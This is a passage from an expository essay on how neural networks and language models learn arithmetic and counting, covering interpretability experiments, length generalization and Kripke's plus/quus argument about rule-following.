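The smallest model solved more than three times as many multiplication problems in code as in symbols, so its failures with symbols can't all come from an inability to multiply. Naganna and colleagues identified the important units for each format separately and found that many of the top ones were the same across formats. They then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in another format but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 units per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying randomly chosen units corrected almost none.

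Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one set of heuristics, which a format sometimes fails to activate properly. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because the copied activity came from the upper half of the network during a run on the same numbers that ended in the right answer. The activity may already have contained that answer, as in Sandoval's repair of the 9.11 comparison.

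### From the largest digit down

The small networks in *Shattered Compositionality* also learned the rough size of a sum first. When adding four numbers, they learned the digits of the answer in order from the thousands down to the units. Zhao and colleagues found the same order even when the networks had to write the units digit first, a format that suits the school method of adding from right to left.

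Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to how much a single input digit helps predict each digit of the sum. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so a partial rule for the thousands digit is useful right away. There is no such partial rule for the units digit, because knowing that one number ends in 9 doesn't help predict the sum's last digit when the other numbers can end in any digit.

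This changes once the network has information about the carry. If one of two added numbers ends in 9 and the units column produces no carry, the other number must end in 0 and the sum must end in 9. Learning the higher digits, which depend on the carries, may therefore make the lower digits learnable. In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained the network on correct answers but ignored its errors on the thousands digit. The other three digits stayed wrong about 90% of the time, as with random guessing.

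During training, the wrong sums also clustered around the true sum in a bell-shaped pattern. The plotted errors at first reached about 800 in either direction, then about 100, and finally about 20. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an approximation that steadily improves. However, a network that got the leading digits right and guessed the rest at random would produce a similar pattern, because the difference between two random digits is more likely to be small than large. A clearer sign of approximation would be an answer of 2,003 for 1,998, which is close even though every digit is wrong.

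The finished networks were close to exact. Zhao and colleagues chose networks with over 97% accuracy on ordinary sums and tested them on unusual ones. Some of these sums had the largest possible carry in every column, such as 999 + 999. In others, the numbers differed only in the last digit, or the total was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
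| Largest carries | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers that differ only in the last digit | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Sums close to a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

Sums close to a multiple of 1,000 should be especially hard for a network that relies on rough size, because a small error changes every digit. The two-number network still got 98% of them right. All these sums are rare in the training data but within its range, so they do not test length generalization. The result does show that a network can learn digits in an order unlike the school method and still learn nearly correct addition.

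A sorting experiment supports the heuristic view more strongly. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort four random numbers between 0 and 9,999. It sorted new random lists perfectly, but got fewer than 10% right when the lists contained one number each of one, two, three and four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only about two in 100,000 random lists have this form.

The network's failure on lists like this probably doesn't come from a simple false rule, such as ordering numbers by their first digit. About a third of random lists contain at least one number below 1,000, so that rule would also cause many mistakes on ordinary lists, where the network made none. The network seems to have learned to handle the common combinations of lengths without learning a general rule for comparing lengths.

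Zhao and colleagues found a related weakness in language models when they lengthened school word problems, for example by adding customers to a story about selling DVDs. All ten models, none with more than 9 billion weights, became less accurate as the number of amounts to add grew. A common error was to leave out an amount or count it twice.

### A remainder of 59 after division by 57

*Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The model was asked for 1,025 modulo 57, the remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57, and told to answer with the number only. Since 57 × 17 is 969, the remainder is 56. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. Both answers are impossible because a remainder must be smaller than the divisor, and a pupil who knows what a remainder is would be unlikely to give either.

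The author then asked about every number from 970 to 1,025, which covers each remainder from 1 to 56 once. The model did much better on the lower numbers, and its errors were usually no larger than 3. For 1,018, where the remainder is 49, it gave 52 a probability of 60% and 53 a probability of 40%.

The post compares this to Claude's two paths for addition, since GPT-4.1's answers of 59 and 58 are close to the right one. In addition, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the sum, so a small table can correct a rough estimate. Last digits don't determine a remainder in this way. For example, 1,025 and 965 both end in 5, but dividing them by 57 leaves remainders of 56 and 53. A model that could estimate well but had no exact path would give answers like GPT-4.1's. But the post reports only the model's outputs, so it is a guess that GPT-4.1 works this way.

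One commenter compared the instruction to give only a number with asking a person to guess quickly, and expected that the model would correct 59 almost at once if it could think first. This may explain why the error goes uncorrected, but not why the answer is above 56. As the author replied, a person in a hurry would pick a number between 0 and 56. The commenter also noted that 1,025 is just one less than 57 × 18, so a rough estimate could give a small negative remainder. That helps explain why an answer might cross the boundary at 57, but the model was also wrong by 3 at 1,018, which is further from that multiple.

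Another commenter found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, most often gives 8 as the remainder of 15 divided by 7. Since 15 − 7 = 8, this looks like a correct procedure that stopped one subtraction early, like the missing halvings in the Collatz networks. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-4.1, because stopping one subtraction early would leave 113.

A false rule is harder to exclude. The model's most likely answers for 1,025 and 1,018 were 59 and 52, which are the results of subtracting 966 instead of 969. But 969 is the right number to subtract throughout the range, and the model did much better at the lower end, so one wrong product can't explain the whole series. Heuristics that work better for some numbers than for others could explain it, but they could also explain almost any series of small errors.

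### When many heuristics amount to a rule

One can reply that a set of heuristics that gives the right answer to every problem in a domain is the rule for that domain, carried out in an unusual way. A pocket calculator can add even though no single part of it can. The addition method taught in school also relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, none of which is itself a rule for addition.

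For example, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 has its own combination of remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. For 226 the remainders are 2, 6 and 5, and for 68 they are 5, 2 and 3. Adding each pair gives 7, 8 and 8, and the 7 becomes 0 because it is a remainder after division by 7. The only number in the range with remainders 0, 8 and 8 is 294, which is the sum of 226 and 68. A network with three small tables of remainders could therefore add perfectly as long as the sum did not exceed 1,000, even though each table alone leaves dozens of possible answers.

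The same network would fail outside this range. Since 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, it would give 53 for 349 + 705 instead of 1,054. Its three heuristics would together follow a single incorrect rule for addition, (a + b) mod 1001. The two descriptions are compatible here because the rule describes what the network computes and the heuristics describe how it does so.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models do use a single method to add. They represent each number as a point on a helix, where the height reflects the number's size and the angle reflects remainders. To add a and b, the middle layers combine their helices into one for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, a name from research on networks that add modulo a fixed number. At some layers, a helix for a + b with 9 parameters described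 the network's activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Units that read from such a helix would respond to ranges and remainders, like those Nikankin and colleagues found. Finding these units therefore does not show whether the network has a single method. That depends on whether they all use one internal representation of the sum. If they do, changing that representation from 294 to 304 should shift every unit's response, and the model should answer 304. If each heuristic instead computes its response directly from the two inputs, changing one heuristic's response should leave the others unchanged, and the model should produce a compromise. Experimenters could also leave certain combinations out of a small network's training data. A network with a general method should still handle them, but one with separate heuristics may not.

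Another test uses problems on which partial rules disagree. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models such problems, asking, for example, whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. One heuristic is to favour the larger number, which here gives 110 cm, and the other is to favour the larger unit, which gives 1.2 m.

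Exact conversion corresponds to the formula

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about 1.96 − 2, or −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less so near zero.

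Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation each predictor explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger length was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Exact differences in number and in unit, weighted separately | 71% | 6% |
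| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In close comparisons, the exact margin barely predicts the model's preference, while two crude facts predict most of it. A model that converted exactly but with some noise would also make errors when the margin is near zero, but the margin should then still predict some of its preferences. This is good evidence that the model uses heuristics that do not together implement the rule.

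Experiments on the network's internal activity give less direct support for the crude heuristics. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the activity associated with the difference in number or in unit, the model's answers changed as predicted more often than when they replaced the activity associated with the converted quantities. But they calculated the predictions by adding the exact differences, so this result does not show that the model uses only crude versions. Replacing the converted quantities also worked better than chance, which suggests that the model represents them to some extent, even if its answers depend more on the heuristics.

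## The view that behaviour cannot settle which rule was learned

The explanations so far rely mostly on a network's answers to infer a rule, a procedure or a set of heuristics. According to an argument from the philosophy of language, answers alone can never determine which rule was learned, because every set of answers fits many rules. If the argument is sound, testing the three-digit adder on more sums will never show whether it has a false rule or misapplies a correct one.

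### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke found it in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and presented it as it had struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he also took from Wittgenstein.

Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because the operation she has always meant by "plus" is quus:

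x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which a speaker's answer of "125" to "68 + 57" is correct. In the arithmetical sense, it is correct because 125 is the sum of the two numbers, whatever anyone thinks. In the meta-linguistic sense, it is correct only if "+" stands for addition in her language. The sceptic accepts that the answer is correct in the first sense but challenges the second, and asks for some fact about her that makes it correct. He allows any kind of fact, including her private thoughts, and grants that her memory is perfect. He is therefore questioning whether there is any fact about what she meant, not how she can be sure of it.

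Her past sums don't provide the fact, since they fit both operations. Someone who has added larger numbers has the same problem, because the sceptic can raise the threshold from 57 to a number larger than any she has met. She might reply that she learned a method: make a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push them together and count the result. But she has also counted only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" she has always meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 when one of the joined heaps has 57 or more marbles. *Kripkenstein*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, adds that the written method taught in school has the same problem, because its instructions consist of further symbols.

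Quus is purely hypothetical for a person, but neural networks commonly learn something like it. The three-digit adder departs from addition at 1,000, much as quus does at 57.

Nelson Goodman's "grue", from 1955, is an earlier example similar to quus. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the first emerald examined after that date. The principle of minimum description length would favour "green" because "grue" has a longer definition, but this depends on the language. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", "green" would need the longer definition. The number of bits needed to state a rule likewise depends on the code one chooses.

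### Predicting an answer and calling it a mistake

Goodman's puzzle is about prediction. He asks what makes one of two incompatible forecasts better when the evidence so far seems to support both. Kripke's sceptic asks instead why 125 is the answer the person ought to give, and he could still ask this if he knew for certain that she would give it.

Reiland's *Rule‐Following II* describes rule-following as acting under something general that seems both to guide us and to set a standard for what we do. What guides behaviour can differ from the standard for judging it. A technician who knows the fault in a broken calculator can predict every answer it will give, but the wrong answers are still wrong. Similarly, anyone who knows the three-digit adder's pattern can predict that it will answer 1,055 to 1,349 + 2,706. Whether that answer is a mistake depends on which operation the network is supposed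 to perform, since 1,055 is correct under the rule that drops the thousands digits.

The most natural reply to Kripke's sceptic is that meaning addition by "plus" consists in being disposed to answer with the sum. Even if a person has never added 68 and 57, it was already true yesterday that she would have answered 125 if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this dispositional account as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to the sceptic. The other, non-reductionism, treats what someone means as a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms.

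One of Kripke's objections to the dispositional account is that people make slips. If their dispositions fix the rule, then their slips are part of the rule and they can never get a sum wrong. A language model that misses a carry and answers 678011 to 555555 + 123456 would be correctly following a rule on which 678011 is the right answer, and no answer could count as an execution error. A defender can reply that only answers given under good conditions count, with enough attention and memory. But it is hard to say which conditions are good without already knowing which answers are right.

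Kripke also objected that dispositions are finite. Addition covers numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and nobody is disposed to give any particular answer when adding them. A transformer likewise has a maximum input length. Finally, someone's disposition to give an answer doesn't establish that they should give it under the rule.

In the solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about an individual determines what she means by "plus". Members of a language community may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they count an answer as a mistake if they would correct it. On this view, 1,054 is the wrong answer to 1,349 + 2,705 because people who use "+" reject it, and nothing in the network's weights could change that. This standard can be applied to networks, but it doesn't identify the cause of the error, since people would reject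 1,054 whether it came from a false rule or from correct addition of the wrong numbers.

### Every answer on a four-digit grid

Experimenters can record far more of a network's behaviour than of a person's. Xu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers, about 1% of all such sums, and a six-layer transformer on 50,000 products. Both networks soon reached almost 100% accuracy on new three-digit problems, but their accuracy on longer numbers stayed at zero throughout training.

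Xu and colleagues then ran the networks on all pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, or 100 million pairs for each operation. Without exception, the outputs matched (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000) for addition and (a mod 1000) × (b mod 1000) for multiplication. For 3,128 × 4,256, for example, the network output 32,768, which is 128 × 256, instead of 13,312,768. These formulas always produce the correct last three digits, but exact-match scoring gives no partial credit.

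The pattern persisted in larger networks, with more training data, with the digits of the answer in normal or reverse order, and on test numbers of up to 10 million. When every training number ended in 0, the network ignored the last digit instead, so it would treat 347 + 205 as 340 + 200. When the tens digit was always 0, it ignored the tens digit. One can therefore predict a network's errors before running it by looking for a digit that never varied in its training data.

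The predictions are nearly perfect, but at least three procedures would produce the same 100 million sums. The network might drop the thousands digits and add what is left, which would be misapplying a correct rule. It might add the full numbers correctly and then subtract the inputs' thousands, for example taking 3,000 from 4,054 to get 1,054. Or it might have learned, for each digit of the answer, a separate way of classifying the lower digits of the input, with no step that adds two whole numbers. Xu and colleagues describe their network in roughly this third way, which best fits the idea of a false rule.

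Testing more sums would not settle which of the three procedures the network learned. The network has a maximum input length, so its answers form a finite list that someone could in principle record in full. The complete list would still fit all three procedures.

Two further results from the same study do not settle the matter. Xu and colleagues changed the thousands digit in several problems and found that the probabilities of the output digits hardly moved. This shows that the digit has almost no influence on the answer, but not where in the network the influence disappears. The multiplication network also ignored the same digit as the addition network, which would be expected if the fault lay in reading numbers rather than in either operation. But Xu and colleagues trained the two networks separately, on data with only zeros in the thousands place, so each could have learned its own false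 rule.

### Tests of abstraction and recursion

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to how researchers test language models. A model's training examples correspond to the person's past sums. A high score on held-out problems, which the model did not see in training, only adds more sums to the list, and so does a high score on longer numbers. Neither score determines which rule the model will follow on problems that nobody has tried.

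They consider and reject several ways out. Appealing to a disposition to add does not help, because one can ask what makes it a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. The theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners that revise their hypotheses as examples accumulate, does not help either. Such a learner can assume that a general statement is true until it meets a counterexample, so it needs to revise its hypothesis at most once. But this assumes that the words of the statement keep their meaning as the examples grow, which is what the sceptic questions. Kripke's appeal to a community also fails, because a speaker lives among people who keep correcting her, whereas a model under test is compared with judgments already recorded for a fixed set of cases.

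Barman and colleagues propose testing two capacities they consider necessary for going beyond examples. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables, and recursion applies a fixed procedure to its own output as often as the problem requires. They tested ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion weights and switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode.

One test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to give the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a second problem with the same structure. In that problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, so the answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

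When two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 could solve the second problem of each pair directly, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.2%. When they had to use the formula, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%, a large difference that the direct scores did not show.

When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, the larger Qwen3 model's score fell to 43.5%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. A control run by Barman and colleagues suggests that the arithmetic itself caused the difficulty, since the larger Qwen3 model scored a similar 45.3% when the same values were already matched to their roles and the formula was left out. Barman and colleagues nevertheless treat such failures as failures to apply an abstraction.

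In the test of recursion, the prompt gave the model a procedure for addition that used four registers: the two numbers, a carry and the answer so far. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, writes down one digit of the answer, and removes the last digit of each number. For 95 + 17, the first step leaves 9 and 1, with a carry of 1 and an answer so far of "2". The second leaves 0 and 0, with a carry of 1 and "12", so the final answer is 112. The model had to write out the registers after every step. The larger Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

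The written steps are more surprising than the scores, because only 24 of the larger Qwen3 model's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55900 + 40560, it shortened both numbers correctly at each step but wrote a 0 for every digit of the answer. Its last recorded state would have given 100000, but it then correctly answered 96460. Across all lengths, the model removed digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the carry right in only 49.4%, about what it would have scored by always writing the same value.

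Correct answers give a false picture of the procedure here. Someone who saw only the five-digit sums would conclude that the model followed the instructions nine times out of ten. The written record does not show the model's real method either, since the model may add well by some internal process while writing nonsense in the registers. The instructions even helped with long numbers. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with them, 26% when it gave only the sum, and 14% when it planned its own steps. Writing out the shortened numbers may have helped it keep track of its position.

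Barman and colleagues also tested six aids that researchers have proposed for extending what a model learns, three of them on addition. The first replaced each number with a single code and had a separate decoder write the answer digit by digit. The second added a numerical signal to the ordinary text and trained the model to represent things like columns and carries. The third, "Abacus" positions, labelled each digit with its place in the number. The table shows the percentage of correct sums for three of the models.

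| Model and longest numbers in training | Aid | Lengths in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | None | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Number codes and decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Added numerical signal | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
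| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Added numerical signal | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

All three aids helped, but none removed the collapse. With the added numerical signal, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the activity of a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, in 84.8% of cases, up from 12.7%. The model still failed on longer sums.

Barman and colleagues tested the other three aids on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They put the correct scanning rule in the prompt, trained small networks on each intermediate state of the scan, and changed how attention scores the input. Accuracy again collapsed on long sequences, although with training on intermediate states the collapse came at greater lengths.

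The philosophical argument and the experiments support each other less than they seem to. If a model trained on 20 digits fails on 23-digit sums, that is ordinary evidence that it lacks a reliable method of addition, and the quus argument is not needed to show this. Kripke's argument concerns models that succeed. By that argument, GPT-6.1 Sol's 20 correct 100-digit sums do not establish which rule it learned, and neither would a perfect score on the new tests. A model that writes (a − b − c)d has used the minus sign in finitely many cases, so the sceptic can ask what the model means by the sign. Barman and colleagues propose that a purely use-based account lacks abstraction and recursion, but they do not present this as a working solution.

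They also expect a model that has the rule to get gradually worse on longer inputs, and take a sudden collapse as a sign that it lacks the rule. This is reasonable when the collapse comes at the edge of the training lengths, as it does in the table. A steep fall elsewhere is weaker evidence, because small errors can also cause one when they add up and reach a threshold, as in Raju and Netrapalli's account.

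### Positions and matches

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) replies that the sceptic is right about some learners and wrong about others, depending on what a learner reads to select its next step. The paper calls a quantity a coordinate if longer inputs keep giving it new values, such as a position, a count or a time. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, so its only possible values are yes and no, however long the input is.

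They compare two ways of reversing a string of symbols. One learner stores each symbol under its position and looks the positions up in reverse order. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it will do at position 41. The other learner has a counter that it moves up one step for each symbol it reads and down one step for each symbol it outputs. It has no access to the counter's value and can only look up which symbol it read the last time the counter was at its current value. This learner can face only eight situations, which depend on whether it is reading or outputting, which symbol it reads and which symbol it looks up. All eight occur with strings of two symbols, so a string of 500 presents no new situation.

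The negative half of their Theorem 1 is that if a learner reads a coordinate while it answers, then for every training size N there is a twin that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input. The twin is the same learner with its answers changed only where the coordinate has a value that training never reached. The proof assumes that such values exist and that the same type of network could implement the twin.

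The positive half concerns learners whose next action depends only on coincidences, the current symbol, an internal state from a finite set, and stored records from a finite set. For every task, there is a size N_teach such that every learner of this kind that is correct on all inputs up to that size is also correct on every input its memory can hold.

If there are S possible situations and A possible actions, a rule assigns an action to each situation, so there are at most A^S rules. Each wrong rule makes its first mistake at some finite size. N_teach is the largest of those sizes, so a learner that makes no mistakes up to and including that size cannot have learned any of the wrong rules.

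To compute quus, a learner needs a state that it enters for numbers of 57 or more and never for smaller ones. If it has a limited number of states and no access to positions or counts, it can represent such thresholds only up to some limit. Once the training inputs pass that limit, every quus-like rule it could learn has already given a wrong answer.

The theorem requires correct answers to all inputs up to N_teach, not just to a sample, and does not say how large N_teach is. It can be very large. He and Wu prove that if the correct procedure needs k states and the learner has K, then

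N_teach ≥ ⌊K/k⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A learner can use its spare states to count the symbols it has read and change its answers after a certain number. With a procedure of 4 states and a learner with 400, for instance, a perfect record on inputs of up to 98 symbols would not be enough to exclude this. A small working memory therefore makes a learner's future behaviour easier to infer from its past.

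### A quus that came out of training

He and Wu built a network on this principle. A trained controller moves three counters without seeing their values, and the counters start again from zero after 2,310 steps. Three such networks were trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols. With larger counters, they then reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Standard transformers did much worse. Across 15 tasks, 19 transformer runs mastered inputs of up to 40 symbols, but none kept its accuracy up to 500.

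Binary addition was harder for the new network. He and Wu trained three copies at each of several maximum input lengths, and every copy learned the sums in its training range. They then tested the copies on longer inputs and on 256 sums of two random 100-digit binary numbers. The table gives the range of results across the three copies.

| Longest training input | Correct output symbols, inputs of 41–500 symbols | 100-digit sums entirely correct |
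|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 72.2–83.2% | 0% |
| 20 symbols | 97.5–99.1% | 99.2–100% |
| 40 symbols | 98.9–99.8% | 70.7–100% |

He and Wu call what the networks learned from ten symbols a "quus", because it agrees with addition on the sums in training but departs from it on longer ones. Training on up to 20 symbols almost entirely removed it. Training on more symbols did not improve results quite steadily, since one of the networks trained on 40 symbols got only 70.7% of the long sums entirely right. Its errors were mostly in the highest digits and the mark that ends the answer.

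Calling what these networks learned "quus" assumes that they learned a false rule. Kripke's quus switches from right to wrong answers at 57, whereas these networks got 4% to 11% of the four lowest digits wrong and 37% to 49% of the digits beyond the twentieth, where guessing would get 50% wrong. A false rule could have this effect, but so could the right rule if the controller's internal state drifted slightly at each step until it became useless. Without their memory, the networks got only 27% to 41% of the training symbols right. He and Wu thereby showed that the networks were not simply holding short sums in the controller, but both explanations remain possible.

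The theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks either. It assumes a finite number of internal states, while the trained controller has 256 units with continuous values. He and Wu added noise during training to push the controller toward a few distinct states. A computer stores the values with limited precision, so the number of possible states is finite, but it is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The evidence that 20 symbols are enough therefore comes from the performance on long sums rather than from the proof.

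Another experiment supports the distinction between coordinates and coincidences more directly. He and Wu gave some controllers the number of the current step, a coordinate they did not need. They tested whether a controller used this number by shifting it while leaving the input unchanged. In a task on arithmetic with remainders, the shift changed 33% to 55% of the answers to inputs of familiar length, and the same networks scored 29% to 67% on inputs of 500 symbols. In reversal, copying and a task with a stack of symbols, the shift changed at most 0.05% of the answers, and accuracy at 500 symbols was 100%. So a coordinate does no harm if the network ignores it, and an experimenter can check this without long inputs. However, the check requires changing what the controller receives, so it cannot be done by observing answers alone.

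### What remains of the sceptic's question

He and Wu claim to have answered Kripke's sceptic, who held that no finite disposition settles whether someone is following plus or quus for numbers they have not yet met. They answer part of his challenge well. A finite table of actions, combined with a memory that can grow, determines an answer to every sum, however long, which weakens the objection that a finite being has no disposition toward very large numbers.

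But the answer relies on knowing how the learner is built, in particular that it cannot read positions or counts, as well as on its behaviour. Two learners can have identical records on short sums even if only one of them can read positions or counts. The record then determines the future answers only of the learner that cannot.

Real memories also have limits. When a string is longer than the counter's range L, the reversal network finds its first L answers correctly and then looks up symbols a multiple of L places away from the right ones. On random binary strings of length n, half of those later answers are right by chance, so

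accuracy = (L + (n − L)/2) / n.

For L = 60 and n = 120 the formula gives 75%, and the measured accuracies were within 0.27 percentage points of the formula's values on average. The sceptic could say that the network never learned to reverse strings and instead learned a rule that treats positions 60 apart as the same. The three-digit adder can also be interpreted in two ways: it learned addition, or it learned a rule that treats numbers 1,000 apart as the same.

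There is good reason to think that the reversal network's errors come from a correct rule with too small a memory. When He and Wu replaced the counters after training and left the controller unchanged, the failures moved to the new limit, which shows that the part that carries out the reversal works equally well with any range. Even a complete list of the network's answers could not have supported this argument, because it depends on replacing a component.

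The theorem does not settle what makes an answer a mistake. In the proof, a learner is correct if its output matches the target, and the experimenters choose the target. They could just as well choose quus. A network of the right kind, trained on enough quus sums on both sides of 57, would be certain to answer 5 to 68 + 57 and to every larger sum that its memory could hold. The theorem would still apply, and these answers would be mistakes only to people who wanted the network to add.

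## Does wider experience fix the rule? Evidence from counting

Counting repeats a single step, adding 1, which is the same for the eighth object and the eightieth. A network that has learned this step should count well in any range, apart from occasional slips. A network that has learned a table of quantities and answers should fail outside the table, and one that has learned an approximation should get worse near the limit of its training range and beyond. A proof by He and Wu shows that enough experience can determine which rule a learner acquires if the learner cannot read positions or counts, but most networks can read one or the other.

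### Counting past 50

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, treat learning to count as inferring that adding one object always moves the count to the next number word. They trained networks to output a running count (1, 2, 3 and so on) for a row of a's. The training rows had 50 a's and the test rows had 100.

A network trained only on these rows has never had to output "51", so it would fail even if it had learned to add 1. Chang and Bisk first tried to teach the missing words by adding the sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data. The transformers recited it perfectly, which only requires knowing which word follows which, but they got no count above 50 right.

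They then started each row with a number, such as 20, and the network had to continue counting from there, so it practised every number word up to 100 without seeing more than 50 a's in a row.

The results depended on the transformer's positional embeddings. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel and has little information about their order unless its designers add it. They can give each position its own trained list of numbers, a fixed list calculated from sine waves, or a single number. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the lists from which the network computes attention, which makes attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Positions past 50 would normally get no training, so Chang and Bisk numbered the positions in each training row from a random starting point.

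The table shows the percentage of correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, for the best of five training runs. The transformers had four layers. In the last column, the network had to keep a separate count for each of ten symbols, and no count exceeded 10.

| Network | Continue from a given number | Count modulo 10 | Count ten symbols separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained positions | 51.9 | 100 | 100 |
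| Transformer, sine waves | 48.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, rotary | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 |
| Transformer, single number | 83.8 | 12.1 | 98.2 |
| Transformer, no positions | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 |
| LSTM, one layer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No transformer did well on all three tasks, which is hard to explain if any of them had a general rule for counting. Chang and Bisk propose that the successful transformers in the middle column subtract the position of the first token from the current position and keep the last digit. That gives the right answer only because every token in the sequence is an a. The rotary transformer fails there because attention computes a weighted average, and the average of identical tokens is the same whatever the weights, so it can't distinguish seven a's from fifty. In the first column, a starting number means the tokens are not all identical, which may be why the rotary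 transformer does so much better there.

The 98.9% accuracy did not hold on longer rows. When Chang and Bisk trained rotary transformers on rows of 50 and tested them on rows of 200, accuracy fell to 22.1%. Transformers trained on rows of 25 scored 84.3% on rows of 50, 30.9% on rows of 100 and 11.4% on rows of 200. These last three percentages cover only the positions past 25, so they correspond to about 21, 23 and 20 correct answers. If the correct answers came first, each network counted to about 45 before failing, whatever the row length. This favours an approximation that works up to nearly twice the training length.

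The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory after each, so it can count by repeating the same update. Its perfect scores suggest that it learned a correct rule, though the tests stopped at twice the training length. Mamba, a newer recurrent design with a simpler update that makes training faster, did worse. With four layers, it scored 97.5% on the first task in its best run, but the median of the five runs was 51.7%. Whether it learned to count past 50 depended partly on the random start of training.

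### Why averaging makes counting hard

The problem with averages also appears in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). Repeating a row of tokens doubles every count but leaves every average the same, so a transformer also needs the row's length to count.

Their main task is to count how often the last token of a sequence appears in that sequence. For a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4. One solution gives each letter its own place in a list, with a as (1, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Averaging the nine lists gives (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and multiplying by the sequence length, 9, gives the counts (4, 2, 2, 1). The rest of the network only has to pick out the count for a.

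This works for rows of any length, but each list must have at least as many numbers as there are different tokens. With a larger vocabulary, some tokens have to overlap. If the lists have 64 numbers and there are 128 tokens, at least two tokens overlap by

1/√(2 × 64 − 1) ≈ 0.09,

so 50 copies of one change the apparent count of the other by more than 4. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, accuracy did get worse as the vocabulary outgrew the lists.

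A second solution works with a large vocabulary. The last token attends only to its own copies, so if there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c, and the network has to turn 1/c back into c. This gets harder as c grows, because 1/5 and 1/6 differ by 0.033 but 1/50 and 1/51 by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues constructed a version that uses four units for every possible count, which amounts to a table. They proved that a layer of the usual kind needs a number of units proportional to the length of the longest row. If a trained network counts this way, training on counts up to 50 gives it no table entry for 51.

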